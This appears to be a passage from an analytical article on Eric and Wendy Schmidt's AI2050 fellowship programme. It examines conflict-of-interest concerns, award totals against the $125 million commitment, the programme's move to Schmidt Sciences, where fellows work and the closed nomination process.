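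Schmidt's own investments attracted more scrutiny, but in connection with a different Schmidt Futures activity. In March 2022, Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of staff at the White House science office. Winters pointed out that Schmidt had invested in several AI companies, including Rebellion Defense, which develops AI for the military, and Sandbox AQ, a spin-off from Alphabet. The Republican senator Charles Grassley (2023) raised the same concern in a letter to the science office, in which he asked for all records that mentioned Schmidt Futures and included Google among Schmidt's reported investments. According to the Washington Times (2022), the payments mattered because the office was looking into possible regulation of AI while Schmidt was a leading advocate of its wider use.

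*Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog highly critical of Schmidt, quotes Schmidt Futures' reply that it was "just one of 20 organizations or initiatives" that had contributed to the fellowship project through which the money passed. The investigation also notes that Manyika was vice chair of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the federal government on AI, while he worked for Google and co-chaired the $125 million AI2050 programme. It does not identify any AI2050 award that benefited Schmidt or Google.

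## What later awards show about the $125 million commitment

By early December 2026, Schmidt Futures and its successor, Schmidt Sciences, had named 127 AI2050 fellows and announced awards worth up to $62.5 million. That is at most half of the $125 million that Eric and Wendy Schmidt promised over five years, a period that ends in February 2027. The commitment may cover more than the announced awards, so the gap does not prove a shortfall, but the other costs that outsiders can estimate are probably too small to account for the difference.

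### The awards so far

| Announced | Senior Fellows | Early Career Fellows | Maximum sum | Length of awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 5 | 0 | Not published | Not published |
| November 2022 | 0 | 15 | $4 million | Two years |
| 2023 | 7 | 0 | $7 million | Not stated |
| March 2024 | 0 | 19 | $5.5 million | Two years |
| December 2024 | 5 | 20 | $12 million | Two years |
| November 2025 | 7 | 21 | Just over $18 million | Three years |
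| By 1 October 2026 | 6 | 22 | $16 million | Three years |
| **Total** | **30** | **97** | **About $62.5 million** | |

The first two sums come from Schmidt Futures' *Fifteen Early Career Fellows Selected to Solve Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and its undated release *Seven New Senior Fellows Selected to Solve Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence*. Schmidt Sciences gave the March 2024 figure in one release and the December figure in a later one. For 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researcher awarded Schmidt Sciences fellowship* gives the division between senior and junior researchers, and Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025) gives the date. The 2026 figures appear in both the University of Toronto's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*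 and a Carnegie Mellon University news article, *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026).

No group seems to be missing from the table. Its totals match the 71 fellows Schmidt Sciences counted in December 2024 and the 99 the University of Cambridge reported a year later. Schmidt Sciences called the nineteen researchers it named in March 2024 its 2023 cohort, so there has been one cohort of Early Career Fellows for each year from 2022 to 2026. The announced awards average $12.5 million a year, while the commitment implies $25 million. Even the awards to the largest cohort, in 2025, were well below $25 million.

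All these sums are upper limits. Schmidt Sciences described the 2025 fellows as "eligible to receive" the money, though the University of Cambridge and Oxford Sparks both said they "will" receive it. The individual limits also don't quite add up to the group limits. In November 2022 each Early Career Fellow could get up to $300,000 over two years, so fifteen full awards would have cost $4.5 million. Schmidt Futures had set aside only $4 million, so it must have expected to give some fellows less than the maximum. The seven Senior Fellows of 2023 could receive an average of $1 million each.

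The totals rose after 2024 mainly because the awards became longer. The December 2024 awards were worth up to $6 million a year for 25 people, or $240,000 each. The yearly figure was again about $6 million in 2025, for 28 people, and $5.3 million in 2026, also for 28, so the average per fellow fell to about $214,000 a year and then to $190,000. These averages may leave out some money, because Schmidt Sciences also offers fellows extra funding for joint projects and, according to Kohlhaas, for computing.

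### What could fill the gap

The most obvious omission is the first five fellows' awards. These would have had to average $12.5 million to account for the whole gap, which is very unlikely. At the average for the 2023 Senior Fellows, they would add only $5 million in total.

Running costs may also count towards the commitment. AI2050 has a small staff and brings its fellows together every year. Its executive director, Mark Greaves, received about $493,000 in compensation in 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*, a summary of the tax filings of one of the couple's foundations. Five years at that rate would cost less than $2.5 million, and by 2024 he was also running Schmidt Sciences' wider AI work. Allowing $2 million a year for all staff and meetings, which is a guess and probably a generous one, would add $10 million over five years.

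The Schmidts might also have more time than the launch date suggests. In November 2022 Schmidt Futures described the commitment as running "over the next 5 years". Taken literally, that would move the end to November 2027 and leave room for another cohort, though Schmidt Futures was probably reusing the wording of the launch. A cohort as large as the one in 2025 would add $18 million.

These additions bring the total to about $95 million, leaving some $30 million unexplained. Grants for things other than fellows could account for it. Schmidt Futures left room for such spending at the launch, and a Schmidt foundation helped pay for the review of the working list. Extra money for existing fellows could also account for some of it. In 2023 Schmidt Futures told the new Senior Fellows that they might be eligible for more support as their research developed, but it gave no amount.

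The gap would be larger if the Schmidts meant money paid within five years rather than money awarded. More than half of the announced total is for the three-year awards of 2025 and 2026, which will run until 2028 and 2029. If every fellow received the maximum, in equal monthly instalments from the date of the announcement, about $38 million would have been paid by mid-February 2027. Actual payments won't follow this schedule exactly, but a large part of the money is almost certainly due after the five years end.

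### The move to Schmidt Sciences

AI2050 moved to Schmidt Sciences about two years into the commitment. In its March 2024 release, Schmidt Sciences placed the fellowships in its institute for AI and advanced computing. Schmidt and Manyika remained co-chairs, Greaves remained executive director, and the programme kept using its motivating question and working list.

Schmidt Sciences repeated the figure of $125 million over five years in that release, so the commitment still stood after the move. In December 2024 it gave the value of the new awards and the number of fellows so far, but did not repeat the $125 million figure or give any other total for the money. The introduction to Schmidt Sciences' *2025 Impact Report* gives no total for AI2050 either. In it, Stuart Feldman, the organisation's president, wrote that the report was "not a comprehensive accounting of everything we support" and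 mentioned a separate programme on the science of trustworthy AI. The Schmidts have not made clear whether they count any of that programme towards the $125 million.

Tax filings are a better place to look for payments, though the summaries don't separate AI2050 from other work. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reports these charitable disbursements by the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the foundation that helped to pay for the review:

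| Year | Charitable disbursements |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $160 million |
| 2023 | $255 million |
| 2024 | $316 million |

The total of $731 million is almost six times the AI2050 commitment, so the couple could afford to keep their promise. The total is weak evidence of whether they did, because the foundation also funds many other things, including the Special Competitive Studies Project.

Greaves and Feldman were listed among the foundation's best-paid people in 2024 but not in 2023. This is consistent with AI2050's staff moving to the foundation from the limited liability company behind Schmidt Futures, although both could have been on the foundation's payroll earlier and earned too little to be listed. Such a move would matter for tracing the money because a private foundation must file a public return that lists its grants, while a limited liability company generally doesn't have to. Someone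 could add up the AI2050 grants in the full returns, but the total would leave out anything paid through other Schmidt entities, and the filings summarised by ProPublica end in 2024.

### Countries and career stages

Schmidt Futures promised in 2022 to support researchers in Asia, Africa, Europe and Latin America. The lists of fellows for the first three years show where each of the 71 worked at the time of the award:

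| Place of work | Fellows, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | 51 |
| Europe | 8 |
| Canada | 6 |
| Asia | 3 |
| Africa | 1 |
| Australia | 1 |
| Latin America | 0 |
| Location not given | 1 |

The lists cover eight countries, but 72% of the fellows worked in the United States, and seven of the eight fellows in Europe were in Britain. Some of those at American universities probably came from other countries, so the table indicates where the money went rather than where the fellows were from. Schmidt Sciences counted seven countries in December 2024, perhaps because somebody had moved by then.

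The next cohort added 28 fellows but only one country and five institutions. According to the University of Cambridge, the 99 fellows of 2022–2025 came from eight countries and 42 institutions, up from 37 institutions in the December 2024 release.

Europe's share of fellows rose from 11% in the first three years to at least 21% in 2026, when ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, counted six of its members, from four countries, among the 28 fellows. A few American universities are still prominent. *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026) reports that five of the 28 were on the MIT faculty, and Kohlhaas names three at Carnegie Mellon. MIT had also employed ten of the first 71 fellows.

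AI2050 has done better at keeping its promise to support people at various stages of their careers. About three-quarters of all fellows have been Early Career Fellows, which counters the complaint that the programme favoured people who already ran research centres. Schmidt Sciences chooses Senior Fellows for their existing contributions, while Early Career Fellows hold postdoctoral posts or do not yet have tenure, the permanent appointment that American professors usually receive after several years.

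Of the 54 Early Career Fellows named up to December 2024, 44 were, or were about to become, assistant professors. There is a good case for supporting this stage, because a new assistant professor has to set up a research group and may struggle to fund unusual work. But postdoctoral researchers often have less secure jobs, and only four of the fellows had "postdoctoral" in their job titles.

### Closed nominations

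AI2050 chooses its fellows by closed nomination, which normally means that a funder asks selected people to suggest candidates. Schmidt Sciences doesn't explain on AI2050's website who these people are, how many names they put forward or who makes the final decision. In March 2024 it wrote that it selected 15 to 20 early career researchers a year through a "rigorous process", but it didn't describe the steps. It has since slightly exceeded that range.

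This method has advantages for a small programme. Researchers don't spend weeks on applications that mostly fail, staff have fewer proposals to read, and a nominator can suggest someone who would not have thought of applying. But nominators may overlook good researchers at less famous universities or in countries where they have few contacts, and those researchers cannot put themselves forward.

Awards are concentrated at places such as MIT, as one would expect if this were happening. But an open competition might have produced a similar list, because many leading AI researchers work at these universities. An outsider would need to know who was nominated, as well as who won, to tell which explanation is right.

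The same secrecy makes it hard to judge whether AI2050 pays for work that would not otherwise happen. The programme is meant for research that is hard to fund, but a release shows only who was chosen and the most they could receive, not what they would have done without the money. This is most uncertain for Senior Fellows, since people chosen for their past achievements usually have other funders. Schmidt Sciences could compare its fellows' later work with that of nominees it narrowly rejected, or ask fellows which projects they had tried and failed to fund.
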